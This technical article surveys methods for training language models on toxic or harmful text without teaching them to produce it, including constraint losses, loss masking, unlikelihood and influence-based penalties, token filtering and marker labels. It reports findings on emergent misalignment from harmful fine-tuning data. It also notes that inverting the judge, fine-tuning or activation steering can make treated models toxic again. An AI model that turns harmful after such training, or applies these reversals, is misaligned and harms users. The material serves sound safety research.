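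A language model can't apply this formula directly because it chooses one token at a time, before the judge has a finished text to score. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, had solved this problem for steering a model during generation. Let R(s) be the probability that a text beginning with s will pass once the model has finished it. The target probability of the next token w is then

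q(w | s) = p(w | s) · R(s + w) / R(s)

which is the probability of w given that the finished text will pass.

Suppose a forum reply has reached "Their supporters are", and the model gives "complete" a probability of 0.3 and "loyal" 0.7. "Complete" usually leads to an insult, so only 10% of the texts that continue from it pass, compared with 90% for "loyal". The overall chance of passing from this point, R(s), is therefore 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.03 + 0.63 = 0.66. Dividing each product by R(s) gives target probabilities of about 0.05 for "complete" and 0.95 for "loyal". A table of word scores like the one in *CFL* would not change the probability of "complete", because the word itself is harmless. Here its probability falls because it often leads to text that fails.

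Nobody can compute R exactly, since that would mean going through every possible ending. A smaller auxiliary model estimates it instead. Its name is NADO, for "neurally-decomposed oracle", and in the 2024 experiments it had the same design as Llama-7B but only eight layers. A developer trains it in four steps:

1. Sample outputs from the current language model.
2. Have the judge label each finished output 1 or 0.
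3. Give every partial text within an output the label of the whole.
4. Train NADO to predict the label from the partial text, using a cross-entropy loss.

Like the next-token loss, this loss is lowest when predictions match frequencies, but here the developer wants them to match. If 30% of the sampled texts with a given beginning pass, the best prediction for that beginning is 0.3.

Errors in the estimates can build up over a text. Meng, Peng and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within a factor of 1.1 of the truth, the steered distribution over 32-token texts diverges from the ideal one by less than 6.3, a weak guarantee. R(s) should also equal the average of R(s + w) over all next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the estimates also satisfy this rule, the limit drops to 0.19 for texts of any length. The 2022 version of NADO therefore had an extra penalty for violating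 the rule, while the auxiliary loss in the 2024 paper contains only the cross-entropy term. *DiNADO* (2023) corrected further flaws in NADO's original design. It tested the changes on translation and on CommonGen, a sentence-writing task, but not on toxicity.

### The penalty and the repeated updates

The language model trains on the sum of two terms:

L = −Σ ln p(yᵢ | sᵢ) + λ Σ KL( p(· | sᵢ) ‖ q(· | sᵢ) )

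Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the training text, sᵢ is everything before it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is ordinary next-token loss, summed over the tokens. The second term, the penalty, compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with the target's. Both terms apply to the same text at the same step rather than in alternating batches.

The paper's formula for this loss omits the first minus sign, so minimising it as printed would make the training text less probable. The sign should be there because the paper defines the term as a cross-entropy loss. The model got better at recognising toxicity, which suggests that the experiments used the correct sign.

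With δ = 1, the exact penalty would be infinite, because the target gives failing texts a probability of 0 while the model always gives them some probability. In practice, NADO's estimated pass rates stay above zero, so the penalty is finite, but it only discourages failing texts instead of strictly banning them.

In the football example, insults make up 70% of the data and 10% of the model's output. If we treat the reply as a single choice, and NADO gives insults a pass rate of 0.1 and other replies 0.9, the target has one ninth of the model's odds of an insult. This lowers the share of insults from 10% to 1.2%. With λ = 5, the value in the Jigsaw experiment, the combined loss is lowest when the model insults 7.3% of the time.

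The developer can now compute a new target from the improved model and train again. The optimum falls to 6.5% in the second round and approaches 6.2% in later ones. At the start of each round, the penalty has the same slope as a plain penalty of weight λ ln 9, or about 11, on the probability of an insult, so the final balance is the same as with that plain penalty. Meng and colleagues likewise expect the model to settle between its own distribution and the target.

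In their experiments, each round consisted of sampling and labelling outputs, training NADO, and fine-tuning the language model. Doing these in sequence is slow, so they also ran all three at once, each using the results of the previous round. This was three times as fast and worked about as well.

The detoxification test without the Jigsaw comments used 50,000 training prompts, split into five groups, one for each round. The first results column gives the average toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts, and the second gives the share of toxic continuations on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minority groups.

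| Llama-7B | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.315 | 23.0% |
| NADO steering during generation only | 0.289 | 14.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.269 | 12.3% |
| Constraint, updates in sequence | 0.259 | 11.0% |
| Constraint, updates in parallel | 0.261 | 10.9% |

The constraint and reinforcement learning gave similar results. This is consistent with the mathematics, since at the start of each round the penalty changes the next-token probabilities in the same direction as reinforcement learning would with ln R as the reward. In practice, though, reinforcement learning scores each sampled text as a whole, while NADO estimates a separate pass rate for each possible next token, which should make the training signal less noisy.

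The constraint's small lead over reinforcement learning is hard to interpret. Reinforcement learning used the classifiers' graded scores, while the constraint used only pass or fail. The paper also describes reinforcement learning as sampling from the evaluation prompts, which would have given it an unfair advantage if the wording is accurate.

### Toxic statements mixed with Wikipedia text

Training only on toxicity data can damage a model's other abilities, so Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B and Falcon-7B on equal parts of ToxiGen and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with λ = 10. In the table, "Toxic" is the percentage of toxic continuations on ToxiGen prompts, and "Common sense" is average accuracy on four reasoning tests.

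| Method | Llama: Toxic | Llama: MMLU | Llama: Common sense | Falcon: Toxic | Falcon: MMLU | Falcon: Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.0 | 35.1 | 75.6 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 76.1 |
| Filtering | 21.9 | 34.6 | 75.1 | 13.6 | 26.4 | 74.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 33.6 | 73.2 | 9.8 | 25.4 | 74.4 |
| NADO steering | 16.8 | 31.1 | 71.4 | 7.3 | 23.6 | 72.5 |
| Constraint on all text | 13.6 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 7.1 | 24.1 | 71.8 |
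| Full method | 14.2 | 33.9 | 73.6 | 7.3 | 26.1 | 74.5 |

Filtering out everything the ToxiGen classifier labelled toxic barely changed the output. Meng and colleagues attribute this to toxic prompts lying outside the filtered data, an explanation that also fits the clean-trained GPT-2.

The table has no row for plain next-token training on the unfiltered mixture, and the baseline appears to be the untreated model. So, unlike with the Jigsaw comments, we can't tell how much the toxic statements would have raised toxicity without a constraint.

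The "constraint on all text" row applies the toxicity target to Wikitext as well as ToxiGen. NADO learned its pass rates from ToxiGen samples, so its estimates for encyclopedia articles are unreliable, and following them cost Llama 4.7 points on MMLU. The full method uses a different target for each half of the data:

L = next-token loss on all text + λ KL(p‖q) on ToxiGen + λ KL(p‖p₀) on Wikitext

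where p₀ is the model before fine-tuning. The last term holds the model's predictions on general text near what they were originally. It recovered 3.5 of the 4.7 lost points on MMLU and about half of the loss on common sense, while toxicity rose only from 13.6% to 14.2%. The two penalties complement each other, since the toxicity target is always a corrected version of the current model and does nothing to bring back abilities that the model has already lost.

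The full method did better than reinforcement learning on all six measures, but most of the margins are small. With 5,000 test prompts, chance could easily produce Llama's gap (14.2% versus 15.2%), but Falcon's (7.3% versus 9.8%) is too large for that. Falcon's MMLU scores are not very informative, because guessing among four options already gives 25%.

Meng and colleagues also had OPT-30B, a larger model from 2022, compare the Llama models' continuations in pairs. It rated the full method's text above reinforcement learning's in 61% of cases and above the baseline's in 51%. So the constraint doesn't seem to have made the writing worse, although OPT-30B is a weak judge by current standards.

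### Holding a model near its starting point

*RL's Razor* (2025) found that how far a fine-tuned model had moved from the original, measured by KL divergence on the new task, reliably predicted how much it had forgotten. This held for both next-token training and reinforcement learning.

A measure that predicts forgetting won't necessarily reduce it when added to the loss as a penalty. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning and found no extra forgetting, though training became unstable in its later stages. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own samples, so the model probably stays fairly close to the original even without the penalty.

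Next-token training on other people's text has no such safeguard, and a penalty seems more useful there. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested a combination much like the Wikitext half of the full method. It mixed in general text similar to the original training data and added a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. With β = 0.01, the model forgot almost nothing but learned the new task a little less well. With β = 0.001, it learned the task as well as in ordinary fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much.

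A developer can also apply the KL penalty to the harmful text itself, with the original model as the target. This requires no judge or auxiliary model. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tried it on Qwen2.5-7B with four datasets of subtly harmful answers. Training on such answers can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The table shows the share of answers that another language model judged harmful.

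| Training data | Unrelated questions, without → with penalty | Questions on the same subject, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 51.6% → 25.7% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% → 2.2% | 22.7% → 8.7% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 35.8% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% → 2.0% | 16.8% → 6.6% |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the harm on unrelated questions but much less of the behavior the data taught directly. It also hinders harmless changes. Kaczér and colleagues created algebra problems in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from about zero to 30–38%, but with the penalty the model learned nothing. However, the penalty slightly raised accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.

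In principle, a target based on pass rates avoids this problem, because it opposes only changes that make unacceptable text more likely. For example, an algebra answer with swapped symbols would pass a toxicity judge. But Meng and colleagues didn't test their method on this kind of unfamiliar task.

Strengthening a general KL penalty reduces misalignment but also lowers task accuracy. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) trained a Qwen model on malicious responses with different penalty weights (λ). Without a penalty, 29.6% of the model's answers were misaligned and its task accuracy was 99.9%. Misalignment fell to 20.1% at λ = 1 and 3.6% at λ = 5, while accuracy fell to 96.4% and 87.6%. A targeted method, which limits how far the model can move along an internal direction linked to the unwanted trait, lowered misalignment to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy.

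Kaczér and colleagues had more success with data selection than with the penalty. They mixed 5% ordinary instruction data into the harmful data, choosing examples that an aligned model predicted much better than misaligned models did. This removed an average of 94% of the harm on unrelated questions and did not interfere with the algebra or the Faroese. But harm on the subject of the training data stayed as high as before, so the method would not suit a developer who wants to keep the model from learning the harmful behaviour at all.

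*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) supports the idea of a target that moves with the model. In its method, a reference model makes minimal corrections to the current model's outputs, and the corrected outputs serve as the target, rather than a fixed original model. On dialogue and code generation, models trained this way reached substantially higher rewards and remained stable, even when they ended up far from the original.

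### What the judge misses

How well this kind of constraint works depends on its judge. Meng and colleagues warn that a poor judge may rely on superficial features, which the fine-tuned model will then pick up. The judge's oversights are more serious when the training text is toxic, because if the judge wrongly accepts an insult, the next-token loss makes that insult more probable and the penalty does nothing to suppress it.

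The Perspective API has many such blind spots. Hartmann and colleagues report that it systematically misses implicit hate, which readers need background knowledge to recognise. It also gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10, low enough to pass even the strict threshold of 0.1, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. The service also wrongly flags counterspeech, meaning replies that argue against hate, so a constraint built on it would make such replies rarer. The Jigsaw results can't reveal either kind of error because the same service labelled NADO's training samples and graded the finished model.

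Meng and colleagues also warn that the model may learn new toxic content from the training text, including things the original model could not have written. Its average toxicity score could fall even as it starts using slurs it learned from the Jigsaw comments. To check, a developer would have to compare the content of toxic outputs before and after training, not just count them. Someone with bad intentions could reverse the judge's verdicts and use the same method to make a model more toxic.

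The experiments covered only toxicity and two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, neither of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Later detoxification research has done little to test the method more widely. Saglam and Kalogerias mention the method in a sentence on toxicity-aware training but leave it out of their table of 13 earlier methods. After Jigsaw closes the Perspective API, only the ToxiGen experiments will be repeatable with the same classifier, because ToxiGen's creators released theirs with the dataset.

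## Changing the loss on harmful tokens

Training with a constraint requires a judge, an auxiliary model and repeated rounds of sampling. A developer can avoid all three by changing the loss on harmful tokens. Training for one of the Jigsaw models used a crude version of this approach, computing the loss only on the classification answer. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson et al., 2025) applies the idea to selected parts of ordinary training text, using a method called SLUNG ("Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate").

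A classifier first labels every token of a document as high-risk (lᵢ = 1) or low-risk (lᵢ = 0). If sᵢ is the text before token xᵢ, the loss is

L = −Σ [ (1 − lᵢ) ln p(xᵢ | sᵢ) + lᵢ f(xᵢ | sᵢ) ]

Low-risk tokens keep the ordinary next-token loss, and the developer chooses another function f for the high-risk ones. Masked SLUNG sets f = 0, which is loss masking. Unlikelihood SLUNG sets f = ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the token, so each high-risk token adds −ln(1 − p) to the loss. This is 0.01 when p is 1% and 4.61 when p is 99%. In both versions, the high-risk tokens stay in the context when the model predicts later ones.

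### One sentence with an insult

Suppose the classifier marks only "idiot" as harmful in the sentence "He called me an idiot, so I left". At each position, the model computes an internal vector and converts it into a logit for every possible next token. Suppose that after "an", the model gives "idiot" a probability of 2%.

With next-token loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit of the observed word, "idiot", is p − 1, or −0.98. A training step moves against the slope, so it raises that logit. Masking sets every slope at this position to zero. With the unlikelihood loss, the slope is p, or 0.02, so a step lowers the logit slightly. A developer could also flip the sign of the next-token loss, which gives a slope of 1 − p, or 0.98.

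| Loss on "idiot" | Push on its logit at 2% | Push on its logit at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | 0.98 up | 0.50 up |
| Masked | none | none |
| Unlikelihood loss | 0.02 down | 0.50 down |
| Next-token loss with its sign reversed | 0.98 down | 0.50 down |

The unlikelihood loss pushes the word's probability p down less strongly as p falls. The sign-reversed loss pushes it down more strongly, and it has no minimum because ln p keeps falling as p approaches zero.

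Later words keep the ordinary loss in all four cases. To predict "left", the model uses the vectors at earlier positions, including the one at "idiot". The gradient of the loss on "left" flows back through that vector and changes the parameters that produced it. People are more likely to walk out when someone calls them an idiot than when someone calls them an expert, so a vector that marks "idiot" as an insult makes "left" easier to predict. The model can therefore learn how the word affects a conversation without being rewarded for writing it.

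Masking removes the loss on harmful tokens, but it can still make those tokens less probable. In other documents, harmless words follow similar openings, and the loss on those words still counts. Making them more probable makes "idiot" less probable, since the probabilities sum to 1. In the football example, where 70% of the replies are insults, masking the insults leaves a loss of −0.3 ln(1 − b), where b is the model's probability of an insult. This loss is lowest when the model never insults anyone. In general, the loss is lowest when the model matches the data distribution with the high-risk tokens removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. If a context has only high-risk continuations, masking gives no direct training signal there, and the model's predictions stay largely as they were.

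### Toxic Reddit text in OLMo's last training steps

Wang and colleagues trained a late checkpoint of OLMo 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for the last 1,020 steps of its pre-training, about 4 billion tokens. They replaced some of the original documents with Reddit documents from 2023 that had failed the toxicity filter for Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. These supplied about 212 million tokens, or 5% of the total. The model had seen little toxic text before, because the filter had removed most of it from Dolma.

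Much of the text in documents labeled toxic is harmless. A sentence classifier placed 97 million of the Reddit tokens in sentences with a toxicity score below 0.0001, 81 million in sentences of uncertain toxicity, and only 34 million in sentences scoring above 0.99. The table shows each model's treatment of the three groups and, in the last column, its perplexity on unseen harmless Reddit text.

| Model | Harmless sentences | Doubtful sentences | Toxic sentences | Perplexity |
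|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | absent | absent | absent | 18.78 |
| Clean baseline | next-token loss | absent | absent | 17.19 |
| Ordinary-loss baseline | next-token loss | next-token loss | next-token loss | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | next-token loss | masked | masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | next-token loss | next-token loss | unlikelihood loss | 17.91 |

To measure toxic output, Wang and colleagues scored the toxicity of each model's most likely continuation of 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. To measure how well each model recognized toxicity, they trained a linear classifier to separate toxic from harmless comments using the activations of the model's last layer. They trained each model three times, each time with different Reddit documents in a different order.

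The ordinary-loss baseline generated significantly more toxic text than any other model. The original OLMo generated the least but was the worst at recognising toxicity, and adding only harmless Reddit sentences didn't help. Both versions of SLUNG recognised toxicity better than the ordinary-loss baseline, and this advantage remained after further training on 150,000 instructions and answers. The better recognition agrees with the Jigsaw result, where leaving the comments out of the loss slightly improved classification.

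According to the abstract, these gains came without an increase in toxic output. That is slightly overstated, since the original model was still the least toxic. In a smaller test with 1 billion training tokens, Wang and colleagues raised the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. Recognition improved and toxic output rose with both the ordinary loss and masking, but toxic output rose much less with masking. The recognition test is also limited because a linear classifier can find information in a model's activity that the model doesn't use when it replies.

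On general text, the four retrained models performed equally well, with perplexities of 10.82 or 10.83. On harmless Reddit text, masking lowered perplexity from 18.78 to 17.14, but the unlikelihood version lowered it only to 17.91, just over half the improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty moved the model away from Reddit's style in general.

Much of this comes from the labels and the slope of the loss. The classifier marked whole sentences, so the penalty also fell on words such as "the" and "me" in toxic sentences. The unlikelihood loss pushes against each word with a strength equal to its probability, p. In an abusive sentence, the most probable words are mostly ordinary ones, so they get the strongest push, while a slur with a probability of 2% gets hardly any.

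### Invented authors

A second experiment tested whether a model could learn facts about people without learning to name them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. They trained only on the answers and marked the authors' names as high-risk. They then asked the model the questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade its replies.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
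|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Next-token loss on everything | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood loss on names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

Before training, the model had not encountered these authors and copied their names from the questions. After training with masking, it mostly wrote "he" or "she" instead, although masking does not penalize the names. This happened because some answers in the data open with a name and others with a different word, and with the rescaled target only the others counted towards the loss. Compared with direct training, fully correct answers fell by about a quarter with masking and about a fifth with the penalty.

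Names are also much easier to label than toxicity, because a program can find them all by matching strings. The experiment therefore shows how well the loss works when the labels are nearly perfect.

### Tracing toxic output back to training tokens

Coalson, Bae and colleagues, in *IF-GUIDE*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, choose tokens by their estimated effect on the model instead of by how toxic they look. They use influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had slightly more weight. The method has five steps:

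1. Take prompts with toxic continuations and prompts with harmless ones. For each group, average the gradients of the continuations' log-probabilities, and subtract the harmless average from the toxic one. Call the result g.
2. Give each training token the score S = −gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on that token and H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. A high score means that more weight on the token would favour toxic continuations over harmless ones.
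3. Treat the top 1% of tokens as influential, and rank documents by how many they contain and how high these score.
4. Go down the ranking and select the influential tokens with their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus.
5. Train with next-token loss on all other tokens, and add λ ln p for each selected token.

With λ = 0 the last step is loss masking, and with λ = 1 it is the sign-reversed loss.

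Coalson and colleagues tested influence scores without these refinements, using them to delete training examples before retraining a small model. Removing up to a tenth of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by a third but raised perplexity by 21%. Many documents scored high because of punctuation and words such as "the", which is why the method subtracts the harmless gradient.

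They trained several models from scratch on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. The table gives the results for Pythia-1B, with toxicity probability scored by Detoxify.

| Treatment | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.85 | 18.7 |
| Toxic examples replaced with clean text | 0.20 | 0.51 | 18.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.17 | 0.69 | 19.1 |
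| Steering by a reward model during generation | 0.02 | 0.25 | not reported |
| IF-Guide, λ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 22.2 |

IF-Guide did far better than the other methods on toxic prompts, which nearly every treatment described so far handles poorly. It also raised perplexity the most, by 19% here and by 29% for Llama-3.2-1B. When Coalson and colleagues applied the method to finished models, in up to 800 million tokens of continued pre-training, perplexity rose by at most 6.5% and toxicity probability fell by a factor of about 4 to 11. For a 12-billion-parameter model in these tests, they had selected the tokens using a 1-billion-parameter model.

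Another set of runs, on Pythia-410M, compares masking with the reversed loss and also varies how the tokens are chosen.

| Tokens chosen by | Loss on them | Toxicity probability, all prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | next-token loss | 0.58 | 20.8 |
| IF-Guide | masked | 0.26 | 20.8 |
| IF-Guide | sign reversed | 0.09 | 21.9 |
| Plain influence scores | sign reversed | 0.43 | 21.0 |
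| Toxicity classifier | sign reversed | 0.21 | 88.4 |

Masking the loss on harmful tokens more than halved toxicity without raising perplexity, and reversing the loss on those tokens reduced toxicity by another two thirds. When λ exceeded 1, however, training broke down. The models repeated tokens endlessly, and toxicity probability rose above 0.8. A likely cause is that the reversed loss has no minimum. Driving one penalised token's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by 6.9, more than predicting two average tokens perfectly would.

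### Comparing sentences that mean the same

Klein and Nabi (2024), in *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, avoid that problem by penalising toxic text only relative to harmless text. They had an uncensored model write several neutral and several toxic versions of each harmless sentence. The toxic versions stay close to the original in meaning. For example, "Let's rethink this plan" might become "That's a stupid plan".

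Let φ(x) be the model's perplexity on version x, and c the average perplexity of the neutral versions. Each version gets a closeness score e^(−|φ(x) − c|). The loss is −ln J, where

J = (sum over neutral versions) / (sum over neutral versions + α · sum over toxic versions)

and α is about 1. (The published formula also divides every score by a temperature, which cancels out.) Suppose two neutral versions have perplexities of 10 and 12, so c is 11 and each scores 0.37. A toxic version at 11.5 scores 0.61, and the loss is 0.60. If its perplexity rises to 16, its score falls below 0.01 and so does the loss, leaving training almost nothing more to gain by pushing it further.

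Klein and Nabi describe the aim as lower perplexity on harmless sentences and higher perplexity on toxic ones. The formula rewards only the distance between the two, in either direction, so a toxic version with a perplexity of 6 would do as well as one at 16. In practice, toxic text usually starts with higher perplexity than harmless text, and training widens the gap in that direction. For Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, perplexity rose from 5.0 to 7.9 on toxic sentences and from 3.0 to 3.6 on harmless ones. Harmless perplexity can rise because the formula rewards harmless versions for being close to one another, not for being likely.

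On prompts containing toxic and racist statements, the share of Mistral-7B's output that was toxic fell from 33.1% to 4.3%. Direct preference optimisation reduced it to 7.4%. Most scores on reasoning and reading tests changed by about a point. Llama-2-7B's toxic share fell from 76.9% to 11.4%, but its replies had so little to do with the prompts that, by Klein and Nabi's own criterion, the text had begun to degenerate.

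They also tried each half of the method alone. Training only on the neutral sentences with ordinary likelihood raised toxicity to 65.1%, because the model became more likely to repeat its prompts, which were toxic. Training only against the toxic sentences brought toxicity to zero, but the model wrote only strings of single characters.

### Choosing tokens with reference models

The methods so far aim at models that write less abuse. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, want to protect a model that already refuses harmful requests when a customer fine-tunes it on mixed data. Their method, TOSS, fine-tunes one copy of the model on harmful answers and another on useful ones. Each token in the customer's answers then gets the score

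S = ln h(w) − ln u(w)

where h and u are the probabilities from the harmful and the useful copy. A token with a probability of 20% under the harmful copy and 2% under the useful one scores 2.3. TOSS masks the top 10% of tokens across the whole dataset. DExperts used the same kind of ratio to steer generation, whereas TOSS uses it once, to decide what the model trains on.

Fine-tuning changed the model most in the first few tokens of its answers, replacing the start of a refusal with the start of a compliant reply. Masking the first five tokens of every answer improved safety a little but made the model less useful, because those tokens also matter in harmless answers. Harmful changes also appeared later in the answers.

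The test data combined 90,000 ordinary instructions with 22,000 harmful ones, each paired with an answer. GPT-4o compared each model's replies with those of a model trained on all the data with the ordinary loss. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the treated Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so 50% means no difference.

| Treatment | Safety (HEx-PHI) | Safety (Anthropic HH) | Usefulness (SlimOrca) |
|---|---|---|---|
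| Random 10% of tokens left out | 65% | 53% | 48% |
| SEAL, which drops whole examples | 69% | 58% | 57% |
| TOSS | 88% | 89% | 68% |
| TOSS-Pro | 94% | 89% | 69% |

TOSS-Pro adds the examples with the highest-scoring tokens to the harmful copy's training data and scores everything again. When Li and colleagues averaged the TOSS scores over each example and dropped whole examples, the results were much worse, so a good part of the gain comes from selecting individual tokens.

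These percentages don't measure how often the models still gave harmful answers, and the comparison model was a weak baseline because about 20% of its training data was harmful. Leaving out random tokens won 65% of comparisons on HEx-PHI, so that score seems easy to raise. The harmful copy was also trained on the same family of red-teaming conversations that supplied the harmful test data, so a real customer's harmful examples would probably be harder to spot.

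*Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, describes a method that needs only one reference model. The method masks short stretches of text to which that model assigns low probability. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI open-weight model, on code containing invented usernames, account numbers and recovery credentials. They then gave it roughly the first three quarters of each value and sampled 128 completions for each. The model recovered 66.3% of the values after ordinary training and 2.3% after the strongest masking. When they masked the same number of random tokens instead, it recovered between 66% and 80%.

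Surprise works for secrets because they can't have been in a public model's training data. It separated bad medical advice from safer advice fairly well, insecure code from secure code only weakly, and fabricated citations from real ones not at all. Insults are common on the web, so many of them would probably have low surprise under a reference model.

### Masking tokens or removing them

Masked tokens remain in the model's input, and a developer may prefer to keep them out. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared loss masking with removal, which masks the loss and also replaces each unwanted token with a neutral marker. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

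Filtering tokens worked better than filtering whole documents. For the same damage to medical prediction, it did less damage to biology, a related subject that the model was meant to retain. The advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

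Models trained with removal could still recognise medical text. A linear classifier on their internal activity identified medical tokens almost as well as one on the unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models got larger. When Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse medical questions, the removal model refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and the masked model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained on filtered documents refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones.

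This seems to contradict the Reddit experiment, in which models needed toxic text to get better at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford argue that a filtered model can recognise medical text simply because its words are unfamiliar. The words in an insult are familiar from harmless text, so unfamiliarity is little help in recognising abuse. The filtered models likewise did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were equally unfamiliar.

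### Wrong labels

If the classifier misses an insult, every method trains on it with the ordinary loss. Masking and penalties have different effects on harmless text that the classifier flags by mistake.

Suppose a harmless phrase continues with one word 80% of the time and with another 20% of the time, and the classifier wrongly flags a fifth of these sentences at random. Masking drops the same share of both continuations, so the best prediction is still 80% and 20%. With the unlikelihood loss, each flagged occurrence of the common word counts as evidence for the rare one, and vice versa. The optimum shifts to 68% and 32%, which makes the model worse at predicting harmless text. The sign-reversed loss keeps the optimum at 80% and 20% as long as the classifier flags fewer than half of the sentences. If it flags more than half, the penalty outweighs the ordinary loss and the total loss has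 no minimum.

Wang and colleagues found that penalising doubtful sentences slightly harmed the model, so they applied the unlikelihood loss only to sentences scoring above 0.99. The unlikelihood version of SLUNG trained on the doubtful sentences with the ordinary loss, so the two versions differ in how they treat those sentences as well as in the loss they apply to the high-scoring ones. Coalson and colleagues report the most extreme case, a perplexity of 88.4 after reversing the loss on text chosen by a toxicity classifier. The classifier selected whole training sequences, and most of their tokens were presumably harmless.

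When a classifier wrongly flags harmless text in African American English, masking reduces how much of the dialect the model learns, while a penalty trains the model to avoid it.

Missed tokens also weaken filtering. Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random and found that even a small rise in the error rate removed much of filtering's effect. They suggest lowering the classifier's threshold, so that it catches nearly all unwanted tokens along with many harmless ones, and training a larger model that can learn enough from what remains. This made prediction somewhat worse on all subjects. The approach suits masking because masking wastes the harmless tokens but does not train the model against them.

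### Retraining a model that understands harmful text

Wang and colleagues did not test whether someone could easily make a SLUNG model toxic, and they name resistance to adversarial prompts as future work. Ordinary fine-tuning on toxic text might do it easily, because next-token loss pushes a token's logit up with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The push is therefore strongest on the words that masking or penalties have kept rare, and the model already represents what those words mean.

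Rathi and Radford measured the effect of that head start for medicine by fine-tuning their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until each predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared the amount of text each model needed with the amount needed by a model treated with RMU, a leading method for unlearning knowledge after training. The masked model needed about three times as much, the removal model 13 times, and the document-filtered model 1.5 times. Masking therefore gave more protection than filtering documents, but less than a quarter as much as hiding the tokens altogether. Tyagi and colleagues similarly warn that a model can still learn masked content through context or repeated exposure. Masking probably gives even less protection against toxicity, which depends less on specialized knowledge.

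Coalson and colleagues argue that their penalty keeps a model from forming toxic representations. In the treated Pythia-1B, the average probability of toxic words stayed below 0.4% at every layer, compared with a peak of 16% in the untreated model. Adversarial suffixes, text optimised to provoke toxic replies, succeeded about half as often against a treated Pythia-410M as against an untreated one. They also computed the average difference between the treated Pythia-1B's final-layer activity after toxic prompts and after harmless ones. But when they subtracted a multiple of that difference during generation, the model's toxicity probability rose to 1.0.

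## Marking harmful text with a label or an instruction

Masking and penalties change the loss on harmful tokens. A developer can also keep the ordinary next-token loss on those tokens and change the context before them. Next-token training fits the model to how often each token follows each context in the data. If a marker always comes before harmful text, the model can learn to write such text after the marker and other text when the marker is absent.

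In the football example, 70% of the replies in the data are insulting. Suppose a classifier puts the marker "bad" in front of each insulting reply and "good" in front of the others. For prompt x, marker c and reply y, the loss is lowest when

q(y | x, c) = p(y | x) · p(c | x, y) / p(c | x)

p(c | x, y) is the probability that the classifier gives reply y the marker c, and p(c | x) is the share of replies to x that get that marker. With a perfect classifier, the best model never writes an insult after "good" and writes only insults after "bad". When the model is in use, the developer adds "good" to every prompt. If the model generated the marker itself, it would produce "bad" 70% of the time and follow it with an insult.

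The model also learns the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier misses 5% of the insults, 3.5% of all replies are insults marked "good", alongside the 30% that are harmless. Insults then make up 3.5 / 33.5, or about 10%, of the model's replies after "good", the same share as before fine-tuning. The model learns the classifier's bias too. Judging by the tweets that Welbl and colleagues scored, the ratio of African American English to White-aligned English would be about 15% lower after "good" than in the data.

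Deleting the "bad" replies would give the same target as the "good" marker does, so the advantage of labels has to come from the parameters that all contexts share. A model trained with labels still learns what abusive text looks like and how people respond to it. If each sentence has its own marker, the data also contain "good" sentences that follow "bad" ones. These train the model to continue an abusive opening politely, and clean training text contains few such examples.

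### Labels on documents and on sentences

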